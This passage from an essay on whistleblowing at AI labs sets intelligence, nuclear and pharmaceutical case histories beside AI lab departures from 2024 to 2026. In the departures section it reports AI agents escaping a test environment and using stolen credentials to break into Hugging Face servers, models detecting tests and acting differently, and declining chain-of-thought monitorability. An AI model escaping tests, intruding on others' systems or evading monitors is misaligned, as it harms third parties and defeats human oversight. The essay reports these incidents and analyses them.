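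The restrictions on Apollo's conversations with OpenAI employees matter most for someone who knows about a skipped test. OpenAI approves certain employees in advance to talk to Apollo. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported. An employee who wanted to report the skipped test in confidence would have to go to someone other than Apollo. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

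Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. These protections are useful, but OpenAI can still slow the spread of an awkward fact that people remember but nobody wrote down. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

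Transluce has a different protection. It takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs, and it will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The board could learn about a problem with an unreleased model even though Transluce can't publish that finding.

Assessors and former employees could make up for each other's weaknesses. An assessor can read current test logs but may not know which ones are missing. A lab could change its silence clauses to let former employees speak freely to its embedded assessors, who already have to protect its secrets. Ines, who no longer has the logs, could then tell the assessors which test to look for. If they could establish from the lab's own records that the test never took place, they could publish that finding without using her words, even under Apollo's terms.

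## Case histories from defense, nuclear power and pharma

Former employees of intelligence agencies, nuclear builders and drug companies have faced versions of Ines's choice for decades. Some had signed lifelong agreements, some had taken money, and some could collect a reward for speaking. These differences affected what outsiders learned and when.

### Intelligence agencies and permission to publish

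When Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968, he promised never to reveal classified information and not to publish anything about the agency, during or after his employment, without its approval. He made much the same commitment when he left in 1976. Agencies enforce promises like these through prepublication review, in which former employees submit drafts and officials check them for secrets.

Less than two years after leaving the CIA, Snepp published *Decent Interval*, which criticized how the agency had handled the fall of South Vietnam, without submitting it for review. The government sued him but conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court majority held that he had still broken a duty of trust by skipping the review. He had to hand over everything he earned from the book, including about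 $60,000 in advances, and submit his future writing for review.

This was harsh, but milder than OpenAI's exit papers in one respect, because the penalty took only the money Snepp made by breaking his promise, while OpenAI threatened equity that people had earned by working there.

A review system also permits speech that a non-disparagement clause forbids. The CIA may remove secrets from a manuscript, but it has no right to remove a true and unclassified account of its own incompetence. If the agency and the author can't agree, the agency has to persuade a court to stop publication. Ines had no such process if she wanted to call her lab careless. She could ask the chief operating officer for permission to disclose confidential facts, but a consent requirement is a review system only if someone has to answer by a deadline and give a proper reason for refusing.

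The three justices who dissented in Snepp's case warned that reviewers might delay a critical book or persuade its author to cut more than secrecy required. They also thought authors would write more cautiously if they knew the agency would read their text.

Almost forty years later, five former officials and service members made similar complaints in a lawsuit, *Edgar v. Coats* (2019), which described a review system with too few staff for its workload. The CIA received 43 submissions in 1977 and more than 8,400 in 2015. The average review took 13 days in 1983, but a later draft report by the CIA's inspector general projected that a book would take more than a year. The complaint also cited a document stating that the CIA would not give authors copies of the secrecy agreements they had signed, even though these were usually unclassified, so former employees might have to obey contracts they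 could no longer read.

The Fourth Circuit's *Edgar v. Haines* (2021) summarized what the five said had happened to them:

- Richard Immerman, a historian who had worked for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), waited about six months for a review of his book on the CIA. He appealed, and eventually published roughly 80% of what the reviewers had first removed.
- Timothy Edgar, who had worked for the same office, thought some of his cuts were unjustified but did not appeal. He wanted to avoid delay and stay on good terms with the reviewers.
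- Melvin Goodman, formerly of the CIA, usually got an answer within two months. The agency took eleven months over *Whistleblower at the CIA*.
- Mark Fallon, who had worked for the Defense Department, waited about seven months and later turned down offers to write articles because of possible delays and unjustified objections.
- Anuradha Bhagwati, a former Marine officer, published a memoir about sexism and sexual violence in the military without submitting it, and feared that the Defense Department might punish her.

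These are the plaintiffs' own accounts, and the case ended without a trial to test them. Still, Immerman's appeal strongly suggests that the first reviewers cut far too much. Edgar's experience suggests that the number of successful appeals understates this problem, because some authors accept bad cuts. Counts of submissions also miss articles that were never written, such as Fallon's.

The court agreed that the rules could deter a reasonable person from speaking, which was enough to let the five sue. But it found the rules a reasonable way to protect secrets. It compared the system to a funnel: authors submit a wide range of material so that officials can find the small part they need to remove. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2022, according to *Edgar v. Haines*, a page by the Knight Institute, a free speech organization that helped bring the case.

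The intelligence agencies have since reformed the system. Under a July 2024 directive, interpreted in ODNI's *Clarification of Requirement Included in Intelligence Community Directive 711, Prepublication Reviews* (2025), former employees need not submit material that nobody could reasonably think contains or comes from classified intelligence. Each agency must have an appeals process, give departing staff one set of written instructions, and keep its reviews free of political bias. The agencies should aim to finish reviews within 30 business days, or 90 for a book. Anyone who writes covered material must still submit it before showing it to people without clearance, including their own lawyers.

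Just Security's *The New Intelligence Community Directive on Prepublication Review* welcomed most of these changes but called the lack of firm deadlines a fatal flaw. Without them, an agency can suppress criticism that contains no secrets by delaying its review until the subject is no longer news. The article cites the case of John Bolton, a former national security adviser who wrote a book critical of President Trump. A career official spent hundreds of hours on the manuscript and concluded that it no longer contained classified information. White House officials then told her not to issue a final decision, and a political appointee with no experience of such work began a second review.

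A lab could adopt the useful part of this system by replacing its ban on criticism with a right to check drafts for trade secrets and dangerous details. But it would be at least as tempted as the CIA to abuse that right, and an eleven-month review could outlast the model Ines was writing about. I would accept such a system only if an independent reviewer made the decisions and a draft counted as approved when no reply came in time. A Knight Institute proposal, mentioned in Just Security, would give agencies three days to review texts under 1,500 words, a limit that would cover most of what Ines might want to post.

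### The Comanche Peak settlement

Joseph Macktal was an electrician and foreman for Brown & Root, which was building the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas. According to the Fifth Circuit's *Macktal v. Secretary of Labor* (1991), he visited the company's in-house safety program six times between October 1985 and January 1986. In January, Brown & Root gave him a written report about his absences. He replied that the company was harassing him for revealing safety problems, and asked to be relieved of his duties until the authorities had resolved the matter. Brown & Root treated the request as a resignation and escorted him off the site.

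Macktal complained to the Labor Department that the company had forced him out. On the day of the hearing, in November 1986, he agreed to settle for $35,000, of which his lawyers received $20,000. He later said the lawyers had threatened to drop him and charge him $12,000 if he refused, though he withdrew a request for the department to investigate them.

In the written settlement of January 1987 that ended his claim, Macktal promised not to testify voluntarily in any proceeding about the plant's safety and to take reasonable steps to resist a subpoena. His lawyers promised not to call him as a witness or encourage anyone else to. The settlement also contained a confidentiality clause. Brown & Root promised not to tell future employers that it was dissatisfied with him. Macktal also had to tell the company immediately if he received a subpoena, according to *Completed OI Investigation Regarding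 Alleged Improprieties by Brown & Root* (Taylor, 1990), a staff paper for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

Macktal told reporters that the settlement barred him from testifying before the NRC, and that he had safety concerns he had never raised with the commission. The testimony clause did not literally forbid him to write to the NRC in private, but someone who has taken money to stay out of a regulator's hearings could easily conclude that he shouldn't contact the regulator at all.

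The Secretary of Labor should have seen the clause early on, because the law allowed the parties to settle only with the Secretary's consent. The Secretary asked for a copy of the agreement, but Brown & Root and Macktal's lawyers refused to provide one. The Secretary got it only when Macktal learned of the request through new lawyers and handed it over.

The public found out about Macktal's agreement because of another deal. In June 1988, the plant's owner settled with a citizens' group that was opposing it in the licensing hearings. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Senate panel to study Comanche Peak pacts* (1989) reported that the group received $4.5 million and a five-year role in overseeing the plant's management, and gave up its official role in the case. The owner also agreed to pay about $5.5 million to settle with whistleblowers. After this deal became public, reporters interviewed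 Macktal, and he told them about his own. Another citizens' group then filed his sworn statement with the NRC.

By then he could no longer testify at the hearings the clause covered. The licensing board had finished them in July 1988, before his settlement came to light, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Workers paid not to testify* (1989).

The regulator was slow to object. In December 1988 the NRC's commissioners wrote that they saw no violation of federal law or their own rules. *NRC Knew of Whistle-Blower Payment* (Peterson, 1989) reports that by the following April the agency was warning plant operators that such agreements were "not acceptable". Meanwhile, a Senate subcommittee had found a $30,000 payment by another contractor at the plant and a similar offer at a plant in Connecticut. The NRC told companies to disclose any such restrictions by the end of July, according to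 *Nuclear Workers' Silence Probed* (The Washington Post, 1989). In 1990 it adopted its rule against agreements that discourage safety reports.

Macktal's silence may not have hidden a danger. NRC staff interviewed him in September 1989, after he had resisted a subpoena and a court had ordered him to appear. Taylor reported that he raised no safety issue the staff didn't already know about. According to an NRC order, Macktal said he had withheld some information from NRC staff in March 1986, ten months before he signed the settlement. Brown & Root argued that he'd had plenty of chances to speak before then.

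This suggests that the clause kept little new information from the regulator in Macktal's case. But the NRC could not know that until it had questioned him, and by then the hearings were over. His interview also doesn't show what the workers with similar deals knew. A regulator has good reason to ban such clauses even if most people who sign them have nothing new to report.

Some accounts of the case make the company look worse than the evidence does. The National Whistleblower Center, whose founders wanted to build support for Macktal, says on its page *Joe Macktal* that the company's lawyers coerced him into signing. But in court he blamed his own lawyers for the pressure, and NRC investigators found no illegal conduct in the company president's meetings with him.

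The Secretary of Labor first struck out the settlement's clause about testimony and approved the rest. The Fifth Circuit ruled in 1991 that the Secretary had to accept or reject the agreement as a whole, since the clause was an important part of the bargain. Brown & Root then argued that it had given up any right to enforce the clause, and that Macktal had accepted the rest by keeping the money. But the Secretary rejected the whole settlement in the Department of Labor's *Macktal v. Brown & Root* (1993), almost seven years after it was signed.

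### David Franklin, Dinesh Thakur and sealed lawsuits

American law gives some former employees of drug companies a financial reason to speak that neither Snepp nor Macktal had. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company for defrauding the federal government and receive a share of the money recovered. Lawyers call this a qui tam suit and the person who brings it a relator. The relator receives between 15% and 25% if the government takes over the case, and usually between 25% and 30% if it doesn't. Drug companies are often sued this way because public health programs buy so many of their products.

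The relator files the complaint under seal, which keeps it secret even from the company, and gives the government her evidence. The seal lasts at least 60 days so that investigators can work without alerting the company. Judges can extend it if the government shows good reason, and in complicated cases they often extend it for years. A relator who talks about the suit while it is sealed risks a court penalty. She also has a financial reason not to go to the press first, because the law blocks many suits based on facts already in the news unless the relator is the original source.

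David Franklin, a microbiologist, joined the drug company Parke-Davis in the spring of 1996. His job was to discuss science with doctors, but he came to believe that the company was using him to promote its epilepsy drug Neurontin for pain, bipolar disorder and other conditions that regulators had not approved it for. Companies may not market a drug for unapproved uses, though doctors may prescribe it for them. Franklin left after about four months and filed a qui tam suit that August.

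The case stayed under seal for more than three years and ended in May 2004. The company's parent, Warner-Lambert, pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $430 million. The Justice Department announced that Franklin would receive about $24.6 million, or 16% of the $152 million civil recovery. The lawsuit also made thousands of pages of internal documents public, a more detailed record than Franklin could have provided by writing an article. Researchers later used the documents to study how the company had promoted the drug.

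Dinesh Thakur worked for Ranbaxy, an Indian company that made generic drugs for many countries, including the United States, and he reported it to the regulator before he went to court. In 2004 his manager asked him to check the data Ranbaxy had given regulators, and his team found that much of it was false or missing. Katherine Eban reported in *Fortune* in 2013 that the manager presented the findings to members of the board, who did not act on them. Thakur resigned in April 2005.

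That August Thakur wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) under a false name. FDA inspectors visited one of Ranbaxy's plants the following February, and Thakur filed a qui tam suit in 2007. In September 2008 the FDA blocked imports of about 30 drugs from two Ranbaxy plants. Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty in May 2013, and the company agreed to pay $500 million. Thakur received about $48.6 million, and the public learned of his part in the case nearly eight years after his first message.

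The seal may have been worthwhile for the investigations, since it let the government collect evidence before the companies knew who had accused them. But patients and doctors were making decisions while the accusations were sealed. The FDA could at least act on Thakur's information before the public knew where it came from. A sealed report about a skipped AI safety test would be much less useful if the office receiving it could only prepare a lawsuit.

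Confidentiality clauses seem to have mattered less in these two cases than in Macktal's. Drug company employees usually sign them, but courts have often refused to enforce them against relators who gave the government documents reasonably related to a fraud claim. But a relator who copies far more than she needs may still lose a lawsuit.

| | What the person knew | Restriction | Channel | Time until the public learned | What changed |
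|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snepp | How the CIA handled the fall of South Vietnam | Lifelong duty to submit writing for review | A book, without review | Under two years after leaving | He lost his earnings; every US intelligence agency now reviews some former employees' writing |
| Macktal | Possible safety defects at a nuclear plant | Settlement limiting testimony | Reporters, then a statement to the NRC | About a year and a half after signing | The NRC banned agreements that discourage safety reports |
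| Franklin | Illegal promotion of a drug | Court seal; probably a standard confidentiality clause | Qui tam suit | More than three years after filing | Guilty plea and $430 million in payments |
| Thakur | False data about drugs | Court seal; probably a standard confidentiality clause | FDA, then a qui tam suit | Import ban after three years, his role after nearly eight | Import ban, guilty plea and $500 million in payments |

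### Larger samples of whistleblowers

Four cases can show how things happened but not how often. Two studies looked at larger groups. For *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (2010), Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello interviewed 26 people who had brought qui tam suits against drug companies. Most of the insiders had first tried to fix the problem within the company. Only six of the 26 had set out to bring a qui tam suit. Others had gone to a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, and learned there that they could bring one.

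This is a good argument for making legal advice cheap and easy to get. If Ines sees a lawyer only to ask about her three months' pay, the lawyer may tell her she is free to report the skipped test. A seven-day exit deadline makes this conversation less likely.

The interviews also show that reporting can harm even people who eventually win. Beri and Baker note that half of the 26 interviewees described stress-related health problems, such as panic attacks and insomnia. The interviewees most often gave integrity, justice and altruism as their reasons for acting, although all of them stood to receive a share of the recovery. I would not conclude that the rewards were unimportant, because people who have collected large rewards have a reason to play down the money.

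Beri and Baker's own 30 cases, which include Franklin's, cover many more industries. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. At least 27% faced harassment and at least 20% lost their jobs unjustly. Four received death threats, including employees of a bank, an aircraft engine maker and a nuclear services company.

Only four of the 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity, and two of those lost it. Beri and Baker warn that the number is probably low because of how they chose the cases, since anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become famous. They also suspect that stress led some people to make poor decisions about protecting themselves.

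Distrust helps explain why people in these cases moved from internal to external channels, a shift that an earlier British study also found. At least 40% of the whistleblowers had doubted that anyone would act on their report, and for many others there was too little information to tell. Thakur's case followed the same order, with the board hearing the findings months before the FDA did.

Beri and Baker found that at least 77% of insiders first reported while still in the job, but the two studies otherwise contain little information about whether people had left before they reported. The best-known results from the drug company interviews concern motives, health and money, and don't separate current from former employees. At least some of the 26 interviewees were still employed after reporting, since they recorded colleagues for investigators.

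Former employees could be more likely to speak than current ones despite the 77% figure. If 1,000 insiders know about serious wrongdoing, 900 of them might still be employed and 100 might have left. If 77 current employees and 23 former employees report it, 77% of the reports come from current employees, but 23% of the former employees spoke, compared with about 9% of the current ones.

Both samples also overrepresent successful cases. Kesselheim and colleagues chose people whose suits had ended in settlements, so they didn't hear from relators who lost or gave up. Beri and Baker relied on lists of famous cases and tried to compensate by recording earlier reports that had failed and looking at colleagues who had stayed silent. This helps explain why a particular person spoke up, but the sample still leaves out cases in which nobody did.

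The bias could push the retaliation figure in either direction. Retaliation makes a case more newsworthy, so lists of famous cases may overrepresent it. But a company that retaliates early and hard enough may frighten a person into dropping the matter, so her case never appears on a list. Ines therefore can't use these samples to estimate how likely her old lab is to punish her. The samples do show that retaliation is a real risk even for people who turn out to be right.

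### What carries over to AI labs

The danger of secret contracts is the lesson that applies most directly to AI labs. Brown & Root's settlement and OpenAI's exit papers were both confidential under their own terms, and the public learned about them because a former employee talked and journalists followed up. Macktal's case also shows that a legal duty to show a settlement to an official may not work if the lawyers on both sides can ignore it. An AI regulator that wanted to know what labs ask departing employees to sign would do better to demand the standard forms from every lab than to wait for someone to send one in.

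AI has only a partial equivalent of the specialist regulators that oversee drugs and nuclear power. The FDA had inspectors who understood drug manufacturing and could compare Thakur's claims with a plant's records. The NRC could tell from a day of interviews with Macktal that its staff already knew about his concerns. Ines's report would go to the California attorney general's office, which doesn't specialize in testing AI models. The European Union's AI Office is closer to a specialist regulator, but it is new and has little record of handling such reports.

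The cases also show that even expert regulators can act slowly. The NRC took months to decide that buying a witness's silence was unacceptable, and about three years passed between Thakur's first message and the import ban. AI models change faster than drugs or power plants, so a lab may have replaced the model that Ines worried about before an investigator reads the file.

Prosecutors did not have to prove that Neurontin had injured anyone, because promoting it for unapproved uses was already illegal. Violations this clear are less common in AI. Ines could report one if her lab skipped a promised test, but not if it ran a weak one. Macktal's case is more encouraging on this point, since the NRC wanted to hear any safety concern and decide for itself whether it was serious.

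The rewards also apply at AI labs when public money is involved. Suppose Ines's lab sold its model to a federal agency and falsely certified that it had run the test. If she sued, and the government took over the case and recovered $20 million, she would receive $3 million to $5 million, more than the $2 million in equity she could lose. If the lab had sold the model only to private companies, it would not have defrauded the federal government, and she would receive nothing under this law.

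Neither SB 53 nor the pending federal whistleblower bill offers a reward. Beri and Baker recommend one for AI, modeled on the SEC's. However, SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation, so a reward at the SEC's top rate of 30% would be at most $300,000. Larger penalties would make the reward more useful to someone with valuable shares and would do more to deter the lab. Beri and Baker add that the reward must stay below the penalty, or a company and an employee could profit by staging a violation and splitting the money.

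Rewards are also far from certain. In its 2024 financial year the SEC received about 25,000 tips and gave awards to 47 people. Beri and Baker cite critics who think the program has too few staff to review all the tips. A small AI office with generous rewards might have the same problem, and a serious warning could go unread among thousands of tips sent in the hope of a reward.

Any reward scheme for AI would also need different secrecy rules. Franklin's case spent three years under seal, and labs can release several generations of models in that time. Congress could let the office that receives a report share it immediately with people able to test the model. It could also require a public summary after a few months, unless a judge found that publishing one would endanger the investigation. Companies would sometimes learn of an inquiry earlier than investigators would like, but outsiders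 could hear about a dangerous model while people were still using it.

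## AI lab departures from 2024 to 2026 compared

Since early 2024, people leaving AI labs have told the public a lot about what they think of their employers but much less about what happened there. The table compares twelve departures, with three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed together counted as one. Most entries on departure terms are incomplete because few of these people have said what they signed.

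| Who left | How and when | Terms | Audience and form | New facts or judgment | Company's reply | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders, OpenAI | Resigned, February 2024 | OpenAI's old exit papers in use | Public and Senate; joint letter, then testimony | Specific: models were open to theft by staff | Unknown | Later joined Anthropic |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI | Dismissed, April 2024 | Says he refused to sign | Public; podcast | Specific: his security memo and the company's reaction | His concerns did not cause the dismissal | Started an investment firm |
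| Jan Leike, OpenAI | Resigned, May 2024 | OpenAI's old exit papers in use | Public; posts on X | Mostly judgment; his team ran short of computing power | Altman agreed there was more to do | Joined Anthropic |
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI | Resigned, October 2024 | Unknown | Public; online essay | Judgment: no lab is ready for human-level AI | Supported his decision | Independent policy work |
| Steven Adler, OpenAI | Resigned, late 2024 | Unknown | Public; posts on X | Judgment: the race is too risky | Unknown | Writes a newsletter |
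| Tom Cunningham, OpenAI | Resigned, September 2025 | Unknown | Colleagues; farewell message that reached the press | Judgment: research was turning into advocacy | Said it had expanded its economic research | Joined METR |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI | Resigned, February 2026 | Unknown | Public; newspaper essay | Judgment about advertising | Ads will not influence answers | No known change |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | Resigned, February 2026 | Unknown | Public; letter on X | Judgment, with no incident described | Unknown | No known change |
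| Former engineer, xAI | Says xAI fired him; sued in June 2026 | Unknown | Court; lawsuit | Alleges that he raised safety concerns about Grok | Unknown | Outcome unknown |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | Resigned, September 2026 | No vested Anthropic equity; otherwise unknown | Public; post on X and interviews | Mostly judgment | Unknown; two colleagues agreed with him | Attention from legislators |
| David Robinson, OpenAI | Resigned, October 2026 | Unknown | Public; magazine essay | Judgment from the person who oversaw safety reports | Said it was strengthening safeguards | No known change |
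| Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, OpenAI | Dismissed, about 1 October 2026 | Unknown | OpenAI's safety bodies, then the public; letter and posts | Specific about their dismissals, less so about AI models | They broke rules on sensitive information | Dispute unresolved |

Saunders gave the most specific warning. In September 2024 he told a Senate hearing that there had been long periods when security flaws would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal OpenAI's most advanced models, including GPT-4. He didn't explain how, so senators could ask OpenAI whether this was true without learning anything that would help a thief.

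Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that HR had given him a warning for sending board members a memo that called OpenAI's protection against foreign spies inadequate. After the warning, OpenAI dismissed him for sharing a planning document with three outside researchers. He said he had removed the sensitive parts before sharing it.

Most of the other departing employees offered judgments. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported Leike's complaint that safety had lost out to new products. Brundage, who had led a team that advised OpenAI on preparing for more powerful AI, wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other lab was ready for it. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) covered Brundage's exit and another former researcher's claim that OpenAI had broken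 copyright law. That claim was easier to investigate but did not concern safety. In posts that Fortune (2025) covered, Adler called the race between labs a risky gamble.

In a parting message meant only for his colleagues, Cunningham said that OpenAI's economic research team was torn between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Someone evidently passed the message on, because *Wired* reported it three months later. Leaks like this may lead labs to discourage candid farewell messages, which would also deprive their own staff of them.

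Hitzig and Sharma left within days of each other. According to Tech Brew (2026), Hitzig feared that OpenAI would abandon its promises about ads in ChatGPT once it depended on the income. Readers already knew about the ads, but from her essay they learned what an insider expected to follow. 10News' *AI safety shake-up* described the two resignations as a sign that commercial pressure might be outweighing safety. Sharma's letter gives little support to that reading, since it warned of a world "in peril" from many crises at once, and Gizmodo mocked its vagueness.

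Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that the former xAI engineer sued the company, claiming it fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks of its chatbot Grok. The claim is still unproven, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents. A valid general release would probably have blocked the suit, so what he signed, if anything, may have mattered more in his case than in most of the others.

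### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon left Anthropic after a summer in which AI models had escaped tests and broken into other organizations' computers. In the most serious case, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information for a task. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that this attack contributed to Coxon's decision to leave.

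In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) quotes the researcher as saying that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was "acting responsibly". The researcher had spent three years studying how to train AI models, nearly all of it at OpenAI. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff had, but that they were racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) first because they thought no rival would be as careful.

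Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that his equity would have started to vest after six. Anthropic therefore had no vested equity of his to threaten. He gave up shares he could have earned by staying, whereas Daniel Kokotajlo had risked shares he had already earned. Coxon criticized OpenAI even though he still held equity in it.

Coxon feared that Anthropic would compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners, but he told Axios that he had not seen it do so. This admission may be the most useful thing he disclosed. Outsiders discount a company's own denial that it cuts corners, but Coxon had just accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives and had no obvious reason to protect it. However, he had worked there briefly, and on training, so he might not have known if Anthropic had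 skipped a safety test.

Axios also quoted him as saying that models now recognize when someone is testing them, and that this had become "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Researchers had already published evidence of this problem, but he added that it had become routine.

His post had more than 115 million views by 9 September. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, pointed out that others had said much the same earlier. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) also noted that his concerns echoed those of others inside and outside the industry. The summer's break-ins probably made people more willing to listen.

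The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the post with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same bill. This may overstate the post's influence, since the break-ins had also alarmed legislators. New York City Council Speaker Julie Menin had urged AI whistleblowers to testify, and The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that Coxon would appear on 5 October.

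Two people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried.

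Their support made it hard to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled newcomer. He had not alleged any misconduct, so their support did not confirm any. Outsiders learned more about the state of Anthropic's safety work from Hubinger's remark about the missing plan than from most of Coxon's post, and Hubinger made that remark without leaving his job.

### David Robinson's essay

Robinson resigned from OpenAI and explained why in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. According to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, he had overseen the writing of safety reports for 12 launches. He had also led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous abilities in its models. Outsiders learn much of what they know about a new model's tests from such reports, and few people are better placed than Robinson to judge how reliable the reports are.

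He blamed OpenAI's basic method of releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards, which the company calls iterative deployment. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he objected that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. A chatbot that fails may give an offensive answer, while an agent that can hack may break into another company, as happened at Hugging Face.

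Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes Robinson's complaint that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. Robinson described his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, and blamed the way they had to operate. He wanted labs to copy nuclear plants and airlines, which plan slowly and use several layers of protection so that one person's mistake does not cause a disaster.

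Robinson's argument gives outsiders a reason to be less reassured by good results in a launch report. The report covers tests from before the release, which would miss any serious problems the company expects to discover only afterward. Robinson also warned, as Coxon had a month earlier, that models are getting better at detecting when they are being tested and may behave differently in real use.

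In the passages these outlets quoted, the former employee accuses OpenAI of haste, but not of skipping a particular test or publishing a false result. Readers can't tell whether he knew of no such incident or whether his confidentiality clause kept him from describing one. By then OpenAI had dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers, so he could probably call its culture broken, but probably couldn't publish records that might prove it.

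OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. Constantin reports that the company had also shelved the launch of a new model that week because the model failed OpenAI's own safety tests. This is evidence that the tests can stop a launch, but it is little evidence of whether the 12 launches Robinson worked on received enough care.

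He also described himself as one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees, after three and a half years there. If that is right, few current employees can compare today's safety practices with those of 2022, and former employees hold much of the knowledge of the company's past.

### The dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information. A week later they published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, disputed this and each posted a separate account on X. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, and NPR set out what they said:

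| | Relevant work | Reason OpenAI gave, by this person's account | This person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | The same investigation; talks with other companies about keeping AI models monitorable | He spoke too much to outside safety groups | He shared no company secrets and kept his managers informed |
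| Wang | Co-led work on arguments that models are safe to use | She accessed an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked to lose it, opened one message by accident and reported it within minutes |

OpenAI, however, said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that they had done so more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. A research leader wrote to staff that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

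Korbak may have broken a rule while doing what he believed was his job. He and his colleagues wrote that OpenAI had never run an investigation like this one and was making its policies as it went. If so, the rule may not have been clear in August, even if it looked clear to the people who investigated him in September. But employees who mishandle secrets often believe they had good reasons, and a company has to protect its secrets from them too.

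The dispute depends on facts that neither side has published. Outsiders don't know what information the three researchers shared, which written policies covered it, whether managers had approved sharing it, or whether OpenAI had let other staff do the same. Korbak said he received no reasons in writing. METR could say what he told it, but declined to comment on the dismissals. OpenAI may be withholding details to protect its secrets, the researchers' privacy or its position in a possible lawsuit. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reported that the two sides were still contradicting each other on 23 October.

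The researchers also denied giving *The Information* the material for a September article about AI designs that would be harder to monitor. They said the article had hurt their work on limiting such designs. They had also heard rumors about a board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never asked them about it.

American law might not protect them even if their account is correct. California's SB 53 does not cover conversations with an outside evaluator. A retaliation claim would be stronger if it rested on concerns they had raised inside OpenAI.

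How OpenAI dismissed the three employees probably affected what the public learned. Korbak said a security guard took his badge and walked him out. OpenAI then told the press that the three had broken its trust, so they needed to answer publicly to protect their reputations. Their letter revealed that OpenAI had been looking for the cause of a drop in its newest models' "chain-of-thought monitorability", which is how well people can catch a model's bad intentions by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. OpenAI's chief scientist had already said publicly that monitorability was getting worse, so the letter added detail about a known problem.

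They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside assessors, to avoid making models harder to monitor, and to give staff clear rules for working with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it agreed. The three had feared that the dismissals would end OpenAI's work with METR, but in November the company included METR among its embedded assessors.

The three dismissed OpenAI employees said that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. The dismissals could well have that effect even if OpenAI had good grounds, because staff who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it. Nobody has published evidence on whether OpenAI's researchers have become more cautious with outsiders.

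### Before and after May 2024

OpenAI began releasing former staff from its non-disparagement clauses on 23 May 2024. If those clauses had been the main obstacle to speaking out, outsiders should have heard much more afterward. Saunders's case fits this prediction. He had answered "no comment" when asked why he quit, then signed an open letter within two weeks of the release and testified to the Senate within four months. But he also gained twelve fellow signatories, a free lawyer and an invitation to testify, any of which could have made it easier for him to speak.

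Leike does not fit, because he criticized OpenAI six days before the release. Neither does Kokotajlo.

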